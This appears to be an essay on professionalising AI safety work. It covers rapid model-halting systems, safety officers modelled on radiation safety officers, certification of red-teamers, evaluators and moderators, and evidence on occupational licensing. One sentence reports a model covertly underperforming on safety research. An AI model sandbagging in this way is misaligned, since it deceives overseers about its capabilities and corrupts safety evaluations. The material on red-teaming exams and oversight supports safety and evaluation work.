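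In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop a model. The central system of the same name tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. Radiation engineers use the same principle when they design a treatment machine whose source retracts if the power fails.

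Control Room shortens only the time between a decision and its effect. In September, people spent much of the two and a half hours checking, deciding and carrying out the decision, and a faster switch would have shortened only the last step.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also divided a model's life into three stages: research on isolated computers, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review before staff use is particularly important because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, with the board's committee overseeing them. In September, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents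 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would give reviewers definite claims to check, but OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power.

The table compares these arrangements with those for an officer at an American hospital.

| | Radiation safety officer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Management chooses; a regulator approves | The company designates an officer | The company's leaders form an advisory group |
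| Qualifications | Three routes set by law | None in the policy | No certificate or examination |
| Power to stop work | Federal rules require it | Officer and chief executive decide together | Teams can pause runs; leadership decides on releases |
| Protection from dismissal | Federal whistleblower law | State whistleblower law and company policy | State whistleblower law |

SB 53, the state law in the last row, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to a manager or the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. Anthropic's policy adds that at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct. However, contract red-teamers may not count as employees. Employers and employees may also disagree about the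 reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI and three of its safety researchers did in October 2026.

### An officer on the company's payroll

A safety officer who depends on a company for a salary may be reluctant to cost it millions of dollars. Karl Morgan made much the same complaint about health physicists who saw their main goal as protecting their employer. OpenAI's pauses in August and September don't resolve this concern, because they show only that the company can choose to stop, not whether a safety officer could stop it against its leaders' wishes.

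Radiation safety officers are still employees of the organizations they oversee, partly because someone has to be on site. An outside inspector who visits once a year can't close a room on the day it becomes contaminated. AI companies need insiders even more, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to reach an outside expert.

The law also makes it difficult for a hospital to remove or overrule its officer. The hospital must tell the NRC within 30 days if the officer leaves the post, and must apply to amend its licence before a permanent replacement takes over. The replacement must also be qualified, so the hospital can't simply appoint a more obliging manager. Managers know that an officer they overrule can call the NRC, which can inspect the site and, in a serious case, suspend the licence. Most officers never need to make that call.

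An AI company's officer has far less of this support. Anthropic could replace its Responsible Scaling Officer without a regulator's approval, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs a licence to train a model in the United States, so a regulator has no licence to suspend. The officer also has no agreed limit to cite.

Lawmakers could supply some of this support without first solving the measurement problem. They could require frontier developers to name an officer, put the officer's power to stop work in writing, and tell a regulator when the officer leaves. The German rule on rejected advice would also transfer easily. If an officer recommended stopping a run and the chief executive refused, the company would have to send the regulator its written reasons. The regulator might lack the expertise to judge who was right, but investigators could read those reasons after an accident.

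## What a certificate for red-teamers, evaluators and trust-and-safety staff would test

A law that required AI companies to appoint a safety officer would have to define who was qualified. American hospitals can rely on a recognised board certificate when they appoint radiation safety officers. Several organisations sell AI certificates, mainly in auditing, governance and security, but very few are for evaluators.

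### What a sound scheme includes

In most established professions, a certifying body defines the job's tasks and the knowledge they require. It examines candidates and asks for supervised experience. It also asks for references, because an examination can't show how someone behaves in everyday work. It renews certificates at intervals because knowledge goes out of date. It also disciplines holders who break a code of ethics, and it needs the power to revoke certificates because a competent person can still falsify a result.

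In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government unit, asked experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields what had made certification work. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a field's governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. Health physics developed in much the same order. Several AI standards that a certificate might be based on were still drafts in 2023, but CDEI advised starting to discuss certification anyway, so that certificates and standards would fit together.

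According to CDEI, the schemes that worked were also transparent, adaptable and interoperable (usable by people in other countries). Health physics certification is not very interoperable, since Canadian candidates have to learn American regulations. The problem would be worse for AI evaluators, because companies sell the same model in dozens of countries, and an examination that mostly tested Californian law would be little use to an employer in London.

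The first step, defining the job, would be hard for red-teamers. Researchers haven't agreed on the scope of red-teaming, and someone who coaxes racist abuse out of a chatbot needs different skills from someone who breaks into a company's network through its AI agent. Evaluators have a more definite job, producing measurements that other people can rely on. Trust-and-safety work is the most varied of the three. The health physicists' design, a general examination with some choice of problems, could suit them all.

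Supervised experience would be easier to arrange. A new evaluator could keep a logbook of work done under a senior colleague, who would sign it. The first supervisors would have no certificate, so a board would have to pick them by reputation, as the health physicists did. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, says the country's AI Assurance Consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI systems.

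### What lasts long enough to examine

CDEI warns that the more detailed a certification is, the sooner it may expire. The warning concerned products such as software, but it also applies to people's knowledge. The knowledge health physicists need changed little through the 1990s, but an AI board could not expect such stability.

Some of what an evaluator needs to know nevertheless hardly changes. For example, a board could set this question in any year. A developer says that its safeguard fails no more than once in 200 attempts. An evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to bypass it, and none succeeds. Do the results support the developer's claim?

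If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't comfortably rule out:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

Even if the safeguard held in all 300 attempts, it could still be failing once in 100, twice as often as the developer says. The evaluator would need about 600 attempts without a failure to support the developer's claim. A good candidate would add that the attempts must be independent. If the evaluator had only ten ideas and reworded each one 30 times, the results would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent attempts.

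Experimental design is similarly durable. For example, an evaluator should decide how to score the answers before seeing them, and change one condition at a time. Threat modelling is durable too. It means working out who might attack a system, what they want and what resources they have. Handling evidence involves recording the model's version, its settings and every attempt, including the uninteresting ones, so that someone else can repeat the test. Disclosure is partly a matter of judgement, but a board could still test whether candidates know whom to tell about a hole in a biological-weapons safeguard, how quickly, and which details to leave out of the public report.

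Attacks go out of date much sooner. A prompt that works against a model in March may fail in May because the developer has fixed the weakness, and the software that red-teamers use changes almost as quickly. Even findings about model behavior can go out of date. GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research, although an earlier OpenAI model had shown almost no such effect.

In law, confidentiality and whistleblower protection will matter for decades, while a threshold in a state law may last a year or two. A board could examine the principles once and cover new rules in a short annual course. It could also give candidates current facts during the exam and test how they use them. CDEI describes a similar approach in aviation, where regulators keep requirements adaptable by setting a required outcome and leaving the method open.

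### The certificates on sale

ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates must already hold ISACA's main auditing certificate or another accepted credential, such as an American accountancy qualification combined with work in IT audit. *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)*, a page from the training company Digicomp, describes the exam as 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours.

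ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* allots 33 per cent of the exam to governance and risk, 46 per cent to AI operations and 21 per cent to auditing tools and techniques. Testing an AI system is one of seven topics under operations, so an auditor could pass without having tested a model. The exam does cover whether a company has made somebody responsible for AI risk and whether its controls work, which an auditor hired under one of the new state laws would need to know.

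The IAPP, originally an association for privacy professionals, certifies AI governance staff through its AIGP certificate, which has no entry requirements. IAPP's *The AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) describes an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30 of them tied to case studies. Only 85 of the 100 questions count towards the score. Holders renew every two years by paying a fee and earning 20 credits. Up to five credits can come from reading, at 40 pages per credit, and up to seven from work such as audits and red-teaming exercises.

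The handbook gives three grounds for revoking the certificate, all concerning unpaid fees or missing credits, though IAPP's general rules for candidates also apply. The handbook refers to seven areas of knowledge. By 2026, InfosecTrain's *AIGP Exam Preparation Guide* listed four, so the syllabus has changed considerably in about two years.

OffSec, a security training company, has the most demanding test. Candidates for its AI red-teaming certificate, OSAI, have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network while a remote proctor watches, then another 24 hours to write a report that a competent reader could follow step by step to repeat every attack. The accompanying course starts at $1,749 and has 50 to 100 hours of material, according to OffSec's course page, *AI-300*.

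The network has eight targets, worth 100 points in total, and two machines with no weaknesses. A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, one with a conventional weakness is worth 10, and the server that controls logins is worth 5. For the points to total 100, five of the targets must have AI weaknesses and two must have conventional ones. A candidate who knew only conventional hacking could therefore score at most 25 points, and the pass mark is 75.

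OffSec also lets candidates use any tools, including AI, and warns that those who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely hard. This is realistic, because red-teamers use AI at work, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Models such as Mythos Preview can complete some simulated network attacks by themselves. A candidate who uses one may owe much of their score to it, and someone who passes next year may just have a better model than someone who failed this year. OffSec could reduce the problem by giving every candidate the same model and asking them afterwards to explain their decisions.

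| | AAIA | AIGP | OSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Auditors | Governance staff | Red-teamers |
| Entry | An existing audit credential | Open to anyone | Security knowledge expected |
| Test | 90 multiple-choice questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 24-hour practical and a report |
| Renewal | Every three years | Every two years | None for OSAI; every three years for OSAI+ |

O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, part of an American database of occupations, gives the AAIA renewal period and says that holders renew through further education rather than by retaking the examination. ISACA requires ten hours of education on AI each year. People who pass OffSec's examination get two certificates, and the one with the plus sign lapses unless they keep studying. Another red-teaming certificate, AIRTP+, is valid for only one year, according to Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming*.

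AAIA, AIGP and OSAI don't test the main part of an evaluator's job, which is to estimate how often a safeguard fails and to work out whether a low score means that a model can't do something or that the tester gave up too soon. OSAI comes closest, but its candidates know that most of the machines have a weakness, and they succeed by finding it. An evaluator may have to conclude that there is no weakness, and say how sure they are. None of the three certificates requires candidates to have evaluated models under supervision. Their examination guides don't give pass rates, although the health physicists have published theirs for decades.

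### An examination for an evaluator

To certify people who test safeguards, a board could set a three-hour written exam on the durable subjects, which candidates could take early in their careers. After two years of supervised work, they would take a two-day practical exam.

In the practical exam, the candidate gets three small models from an imaginary developer, who says that each one refuses at least 99 per cent of requests for a secret code word. The code word stands in for dangerous information, so nobody has to handle the real thing. The board has weakened some of the models in ways that appear only under certain conditions, and the candidate doesn't know how many. Every candidate has the same computing budget and AI assistant.

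The board also supplies a faulty scoring program, which sometimes counts a polite refusal as a success for the attacker when the refusal repeats part of the request. Candidates will report too high a failure rate unless they read a sample of the conversations and notice the error.

On the second afternoon, the developer tells the candidate that one bad set of results came from an out-of-date version of the model and asks them to leave it out. A good evaluator would check the version in the logs and report the results either way, with an explanation. The board would learn whether the candidate recognises the problem, but not how they would treat a real client whose fees they depended on, because candidates know they are being examined.

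Two examiners then question the candidate for half an hour. The marks might be divided like this:

| Task | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, written before any testing | 20 | A definite claim to test, a likely attacker, a scoring rule and a number of attempts |
| Testing | 20 | Varied attacks, sensible use of the budget and complete logs |
| Checking the evidence | 20 | Finding the scoring fault and correcting the results |
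| Conclusions | 20 | Right verdicts, with honest ranges of uncertainty |
| Report and disclosure | 10 | Another evaluator could repeat the work, and the dangerous details go only to the developer |
| Questioning | 10 | The candidate can defend the choices made |

To pass, a candidate would need a total of 70 marks and at least half the marks on every task. Anyone who invented or deleted a result would fail outright. Most of the marks would be for method. Each correct verdict would earn only three marks, because a candidate who guessed would be right about all three models one time in eight.

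Before using the examination, the board should try it on experienced evaluators and on good programmers who have never tested a model. If the programmers did just as well, the examination would be testing general cleverness, and the board would have to start again. Once developers are willing to share real faults from retired models, the board should include some of them, because planted faults may be easier to find.

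Marking would take a lot of examiners' time. If two examiners each spent five hours on a candidate, 200 candidates would take 2,000 hours, about as long as the health physicists' board spends on an entire Part II examination. The AI board would also have to build new models for every sitting, because candidates would tell others about the ones they had tested.

The written exam could stay valid for an entire career. The practical exam might expire after two years, with a half-day version for renewal that used a recent model. Two years is a guess, half the health physicists' interval but long enough for models to be replaced several times. The board could check it by retesting a few volunteers after one year and again after two, then setting the interval to when their scores began to fall.

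### A certificate for trust-and-safety staff

Trust-and-safety staff already have a membership body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). It grew out of a 2018 conference in Santa Clara, California, where people in the field saw that they needed more contact with each other, much as the Oak Ridge graduates had. TSPA's *About Us* estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide. Some review posts, while others investigate fraud, answer police requests or build moderation software.

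Students and researchers can join too, according to TSPA's *Become A Member*. Staff review each application, and individual members pay $250 a year, with discounts based on where they live and work, according to TSPA's *Become Part of Our Community*. The association doesn't test its members, but its volunteer-written *Trust & Safety Curriculum* provides the beginnings of a body of knowledge.

In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) argue that trust and safety "does not yet meet the requirements of a profession", because it demands no formal education, training or licence. They interviewed 47 people, most of them current or former managers and directors. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight had taken political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. The rest came from the humanities or media studies.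 Unlike a health physics board, which can assume that every candidate has a science degree, a trust-and-safety board couldn't assume that its candidates had studied the same subject.

The skills Shulruff and Menking found most important were also unlike a physicist's. Their interviewees relied on curiosity, on working with others, and on seeing a case from several points of view. Multiple-choice questions would fail to test most of these skills. A board could instead give candidates an unfamiliar policy and a dozen difficult cases, and ask them to decide each case, explain the decision and say what further information would change it. The board would first have to try the cases on experienced staff and drop any that split them evenly, because those cases have no right answer.

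A code of ethics might be harder to write than the examination. Shulruff and Menking found that their interviewees wanted above all to protect users. They acknowledge that Denyer Willis, in an earlier study based on 64 interviews, concluded that trust-and-safety staff mainly protected their companies. A code would have to specify whose interests come first when a profitable feature is hurting people, and employers might not want their staff to sign it.

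The size of the field is another obstacle. A hand-marked practical for 100,000 people would take a million hours at ten examiner-hours per candidate. A board would probably have to use a test that takes less examiner time for most staff, and keep the practical for those who write policy, decide appeals or supervise others.

### Reviewers who are exposed to harm

Like radiation workers, and unlike most evaluators, content reviewers can be injured by their work. They may see murder, torture and child sexual abuse, and often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide what to do about it.

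Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, using a ten-question measure of psychological distress scored from 0 to 40. About 24 per cent of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and 34 per cent scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. Earlier research had found higher figures, 35 and 48 per cent, but it relied on an open online survey, which people with bad experiences may have been keener to answer. The new survey may understate distress because it covered only people still in the job, who had been there for less than two years on average, and so missed anyone who had left because of the harm.

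More than a quarter of the moderators saw material they found distressing every day. They scored 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, the term that radiation scientists use. But the two less exposed groups differed by only 0.2 points, so distress doesn't seem to rise steadily with exposure. The cause is also uncertain, because the moderators reported how often they saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more of it distressing.

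Employers usually respond by offering counselling. In this survey, moderators who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering, than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed, whether or not they used the service. A counsellor who reports to the employer may therefore be of limited use.

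Red-teamers face a related hazard. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) point out that red-teamers have to help create harmful material rather than just look at it as moderators do, sometimes by playing a racist or an abuser for hours. Some red-teamers have described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt. Pendse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual person they knew wasn't real. The volunteers still showed physical signs of stress, even when the virtual person communicated only by text.

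The evidence on red-teamers comes mostly from interviews and press accounts, so nobody can say how common these problems are. In one of Anthropic's studies, red-teamers reported feeling positive about the work. An examination for red-teamers should still cover how to divide up the worst tasks and when to stop, as the health physicists' examination covers protecting oneself.

### Settlements, and limits on exposure

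The largest known payment to moderators is the $52 million that Facebook agreed to pay in 2020 to settle a lawsuit brought in 2018 by Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators* reports that the settlement covered 11,250 people, who would get at least $1,000 each and up to $50,000 with a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. That averages about $4,600 a person before legal costs. The court gave final approval in July 2021, according to Top Class Actions. PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* reports that Facebook also had to improve its moderation tools and make its contractors provide sessions with licensed counsellors.

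Moderators elsewhere are still in court. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports that more than 140 people who moderated Facebook from Nairobi have sued both Meta, which owns Facebook, and the contractor that employed them. Meta has also faced lawsuits in Ghana. According to Spence and DeMarco, a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to the job.

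Moderators are still asking for the kind of legal exposure limit that radiation workers already have. Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* reports that an international alliance of moderators' unions formed in Nairobi in April 2025, and that its first demand was for mental-health rules that included exposure limits. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* lists strict time limits on harmful content first among eight proposals, along with blurring images and showing them in grey. Of the 206 moderators the union surveyed, 81 per cent said their employer should do more for their mental health.

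Some companies already have tools that reduce exposure, but pay can discourage people from using them. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they turned off image blurring because it made their labels less accurate and lowered their performance scores. Two said they could opt out of the worst material, but then received little or no work and weren't paid for the time. Up to half of some moderators' income came from productivity bonuses, whereas a radiation worker who reaches the dose limit can't take on more exposure to earn a bonus. An exposure limit for moderators would therefore have to protect their pay too.

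Employers could measure exposure to severe material more easily than they could treat its effects. Moderation software can record what each reviewer opens and for how long, so a company could add up the minutes of such material each person views in a month. It could also weight those minutes by type of material, as health physicists weight alpha particles more heavily than X-rays. But nobody has worked out the weights, and a video that barely affects one reviewer may distress another for years.

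A simpler rule would limit the number of days a week on which anyone reviews severe material. This would reduce the total harm if the harm comes mainly from seeing such material every day, as the step in Spence and DeMarco's figures may suggest. If harm is instead proportional to exposure, rotating staff would only spread the same amount across more people. A trial that randomly assigned teams to different rotas could test whether rotation reduces the total.

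### When AI does the reviewing

A certificate for content reviewers might arrive just as the job disappears. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The company reportedly wanted to exceed 90 per cent by the end of the year, though *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) specifies that this applied only to certain formats. TikTok is making similar cuts, and some of the moderators it fired are opposing them, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

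Meta (2026) says that AI will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which could benefit reviewers' health because these reviews are probably the most harmful part of the job. It says people will handle the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts the company has disabled and reports to the police, and experts will "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" the AI systems. A certificate that tested only how well people sort posts would cover none of this work.

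Meta and its staff disagree about how well the change is going. In November 2026 employees described it as "a mess", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams had lost up to half their people. Meta replied that its latest systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations.

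Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10 per cent of decisions wrong in every language. An AI system gets 8 per cent wrong in the major languages, which make up nine-tenths of the posts, and 15 per cent wrong in the others. Its overall error rate is:

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%

That is 13 per cent fewer mistakes than the humans made, but speakers of the smaller languages get 50 per cent more mistakes. These rates are invented, but a supervisor who looked only at the average would miss a real problem of this kind.

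Finding it requires the same statistics as the evaluator's written paper. If the supervisor checks 400 decisions at random, only about 40 will be in the smaller languages. Six mistakes among those 40 would be 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 29 per cent, so the AI might be no worse than the people it replaced. If all 400 decisions were in the smaller languages and the error rate were the same, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 19 per cent, and the supervisor would have good evidence to take to the engineers.

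A trust-and-safety examination could use this task. The candidate would receive a large file of an AI system's decisions, choose which to check, estimate the error rates and decide which kinds of case to send back to people. The supervisor would still need to know the policy well enough to recognise a mistake and have to look at some terrible things. UNI Global Union argues that automation leaves moderators with the cases that AI can't handle, which makes the remaining work more intense. A company could cut its reviewers' total exposure by nine-tenths and still increase the exposure of each of the few who stayed.

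## Whether certification and licensing improve the work

Candidates would need months to study for an evaluators' examination, and a board would need thousands of hours to mark it. That effort makes sense only if certified evaluators test models better than uncertified ones, or if certification helps employers find good evaluators. Economists have studied the same question in other occupations, mostly ones that require a licence.

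Comparing licensed workers with unlicensed ones proves little, because people who qualify may have been better to begin with. Stronger studies compare how results change in a state that starts requiring a licence and in one that doesn't. In theory, licensing could improve the work by pushing out incompetent workers and making the others learn something, or worsen it by raising prices until some customers turn to somebody less competent.

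### Midwives

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require midwives to have a licence. Early in this period, most women gave birth at home and a single doctor or midwife was responsible, so a death was fairly directly connected to one person's work, which is rare in a modern hospital.

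In its simplest form, their model was:

ln(maternal deaths per 100,000 births) = b × (licence required) + state effect + year effect

The state effect covers lasting differences between states, and the year effect covers nationwide changes, such as new drugs. The estimate of b was −0.076, and e^(−0.076) is about 0.927, so the laws cut maternal deaths by about 7.3 per cent. Anderson and colleagues also ran the calculation on the death rate itself and found about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If the laws helped only the mothers who used midwives, and didn't change how many did, those mothers' death rate fell by about 7.3/40, or 18 per cent.

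Two checks support this result. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in these states before the laws took effect. The laws also did not reduce deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen too if the cause were doctors and the public learning more about hygiene.

The states' requirements varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. Wisconsin required a diploma from a midwifery school and an examination with questions such as how to recognise kidney trouble in a pregnant woman. Even the least demanding laws, which typically required some basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, cut deaths by about 5 per cent. Deaths fell no further in states that required an examination. They fell by nearly 13 per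 cent in states that required a diploma, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the diploma made the difference.

A little instruction probably helped midwives so much because they had something specific to learn. Their training taught them to keep their hands and equipment clean, to leave a normal birth alone and to recognise when they needed a doctor. Evaluators have a few habits of this kind, such as reading a sample of conversations to check that the scoring program works, and a short compulsory course could teach them. Enforcement probably mattered as well. Deaths fell more in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, than in the countryside.

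The benefit may have lasted for decades. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023) links being born under a midwifery law to 2.5 per cent lower cumulative mortality in American death records from 1979 to 2020.

Later rules for health workers have a weaker record. Anderson and colleagues describe a study that found air force recruits from states with the strictest dental licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. Kiser (2024) studied states that recently began licensing midwives who aren't nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent because women had more choice, but Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

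The early midwifery laws introduced standards where there had been none, which is closer to the position of AI evaluation today. Public health officials could check whether those laws were working by counting maternal deaths, but nobody has an equivalent count of the dangerous faults that AI evaluators miss.

### Teachers

Teaching is a useful comparison because researchers can measure how much each teacher's students learn. American states often call the teaching credential a certificate, but it is a licence because the law generally requires public school teachers to have one.

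In 2010 Texas replaced its examination for teachers of young children with a harder one that also covered material for the next two grades. First-attempt pass rates fell from 94 to 77 per cent among white candidates and from 68 to 45 per cent among Black and Hispanic candidates. *Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams* (Deneault, Riehl and Zou, 2026) found that teachers who had passed the harder examination were about as good at raising their students' test scores as those who had passed the old one. The harder examination had therefore turned away many more people without selecting better teachers. Student achievement didn't measurably improve either.

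Deneault and colleagues also compared candidates who scored just below the pass mark with those who scored just above it, since the two groups should be almost identical apart from the result. Narrowly failing cost white candidates about $7,800 in earnings over ten years, and Black and Hispanic candidates about $12,200. Most of those who failed eventually passed and became teachers, so delay caused much of the loss.

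Angrist and Guryan found a similar pattern across the country. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, they estimate that compulsory testing raised teachers' pay by 3 to 5 per cent, with no rise in quality as measured by teachers' educational backgrounds. In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, however, Larsen, Ju and colleagues found that stricter rules, especially on academic coursework, raised the lower end of the quality range among secondary school teachers. But they measured quality by how selective a teacher's university was, not by classroom performance.

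Realistic practical tests may not do better than written ones. By 2018, eight states had tried the edTPA, which required trainee teachers to spend a semester preparing lesson plans, videos of their teaching and reports on how it went. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, Bobby Chung and Jian Zou report that the test reduced the number of graduates from teacher training by 9 to 11 per cent. They found no evidence that students' scores improved, and new teachers who had taken the test felt less prepared. They suggest that the project may have distracted trainees from learning to teach.

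A practical examination, including the two-day one with the faulty scoring program, can closely resemble an evaluator's job and still fail to improve evaluators' work.

Relaxing the rules has drawbacks too. After Texas loosened its training requirements for teachers, a large for-profit training industry grew. *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?* (Deneault and Riehl, 2026) found that teachers from these programmes taught less effectively and left sooner than those with standard training. But schools also needed fewer uncertified teachers, who did even worse, and the net effect on students was zero. Similarly, if a licence made AI evaluators scarce, a company might give their work to an unlicensed engineer with a different job title.

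### Plumbers, prices and entry

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied individual transactions on a large online platform where people hire tradespeople, such as plumbers and electricians, for home improvement. Customers could see past reviews and whether the platform had verified a worker's licence, and the reviews affected their choices more. In states with stricter licensing, customers had fewer competing offers and paid higher prices, but they were no more satisfied.

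Customer satisfaction is a limited measure of quality, since a customer can see whether new taps work but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. AI evaluation is closer to wiring, because a company that commissions a test may not find out for a year that the evaluator missed something. The company may also be happiest with an evaluator who finds nothing. Client reviews would therefore be a poor substitute for a credential.

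In *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, Blair and Fisher studied how often customers' searches on digital platforms led to a match. Experts they had asked predicted that licensing would increase the rate at which searches were accepted, but it did not.

Economists agree more about how licensing affects pay and entry than about how it affects quality. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17 to 27 per cent. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license*, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimate that licensing raises average wages by 15 per cent.

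In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022), Kleiner and Soltas conclude that licensing removes about 12 per cent of an occupation's surplus, which is the value that workers and customers get from it beyond what it costs them. Customers seem to value licensed work more, enough to offset 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Workers bear 70 per cent of the loss, because higher wages cover only 60 per cent of what they spend on the required training.

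This estimate applies to occupations that only some states license, such as fitting spectacles, which needs a licence in 21 states. In the published version, *A welfare analysis of occupational licensing in US states* (2023), the effects look better for occupations that more states license. The average may therefore be a poor guide to work where mistakes can kill people. Cutting the number of people who fit spectacles by a fifth would also do less harm than cutting the number able to test a frontier model by the same share.

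Blair and Chung cite an estimate by Janna Johnson and Kleiner that state-specific licences reduce moves between states by 36 per cent, while national licences have no such effect. Separate state licences would hinder even AI evaluators who never move, since an evaluator in California may test a model for a New York company from home.

### Voluntary certificates

The studies of lower employment and higher prices concern compulsory licences, and a voluntary certificate should do less of this damage. It can also be useful without making anyone better at the job. Suppose 100 people want to be evaluators and half would be good at it. An examination passes 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the others:

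good evaluators who pass: 0.8 × 50 = 40

poor evaluators who pass: 0.2 × 50 = 10

In a hypothetical field of 100 evaluators, half of them good, an examination passes 40 of the good ones and 10 of the others. An employer who hires a certificate holder then has an 80 per cent chance of getting a good evaluator, compared with 50 per cent without the examination. If the law made the certificate compulsory, it would halve the field and bar the ten good evaluators who failed. Under a voluntary scheme, those ten could still work for anyone who knows how good they are. The pass rates are invented, and a real examination might separate people less well.

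Teaching also offers some evidence on voluntary certificates. Experienced American teachers can apply for National Board certification, which the law doesn't require. *Driven by Data Appendix B*, from the American education policy group NCTQ, describes a Florida study in which certified teachers' students did slightly better on tests. Students' results were linked a little more strongly to whether their teacher had ever failed the compulsory licensing test. Younger pupils whose teacher had failed scored 0.036 standard deviations lower in mathematics, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Both links are small, and neither establishes that the credential caused the difference.

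Certified health physicists have salaries $19,000 higher than uncertified ones, but this doesn't show that they do better work, since compulsory testing raised teachers' pay without raising their quality. A more useful study would use the radiation dose records that nuclear power stations send to the NRC. Researchers could compare stations where a certified manager replaced an uncertified one with stations where nothing changed. They would have to allow for the work each station did that year, because repairs inside a reactor expose people to more radiation than routine operation does.

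Counting violations would be a less informative way to measure whether certification improves the work, because a good radiation safety officer may find and report problems that a careless one misses. A site's record could therefore get worse when it appoints a better officer. AI companies have the same difficulty, because a better red-teamer finds more of a model's flaws and so makes the model look worse.

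A voluntary certificate for evaluators would be easier to study than a teaching licence. The law keeps people who fail a compulsory test out of the job, so researchers seldom see how well they would have done it. Evaluators who failed a voluntary examination could keep working, and a year later the board could give everyone who had taken it a new set of models with hidden faults. If the high scorers found no more faults than the low scorers, the certificate would be a poor guide for employers, and the board should change the examination or stop selling it.

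### The software engineer's licence

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. No software examination existed yet, so the state's engineering board licensed experienced people based on their records, much as the health physicists had done with their founders.

In 1999 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, decided that licensing software engineers was premature. It argued that software engineering had no settled body of knowledge that would make a practitioner's programs safe, and that a licence might give the public false confidence. The ACM then withdrew from a project with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the work was leading towards licensing. Supporters of licensing replied that software already controlled medical machines and aircraft, and that other branches of engineering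 had also begun licensing with incomplete knowledge.

In 2013, NCEES, the council of American state boards that license engineers, finally added an examination to those it offered for civil, mechanical and other engineers. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and NCEES stopped offering it after April 2019.

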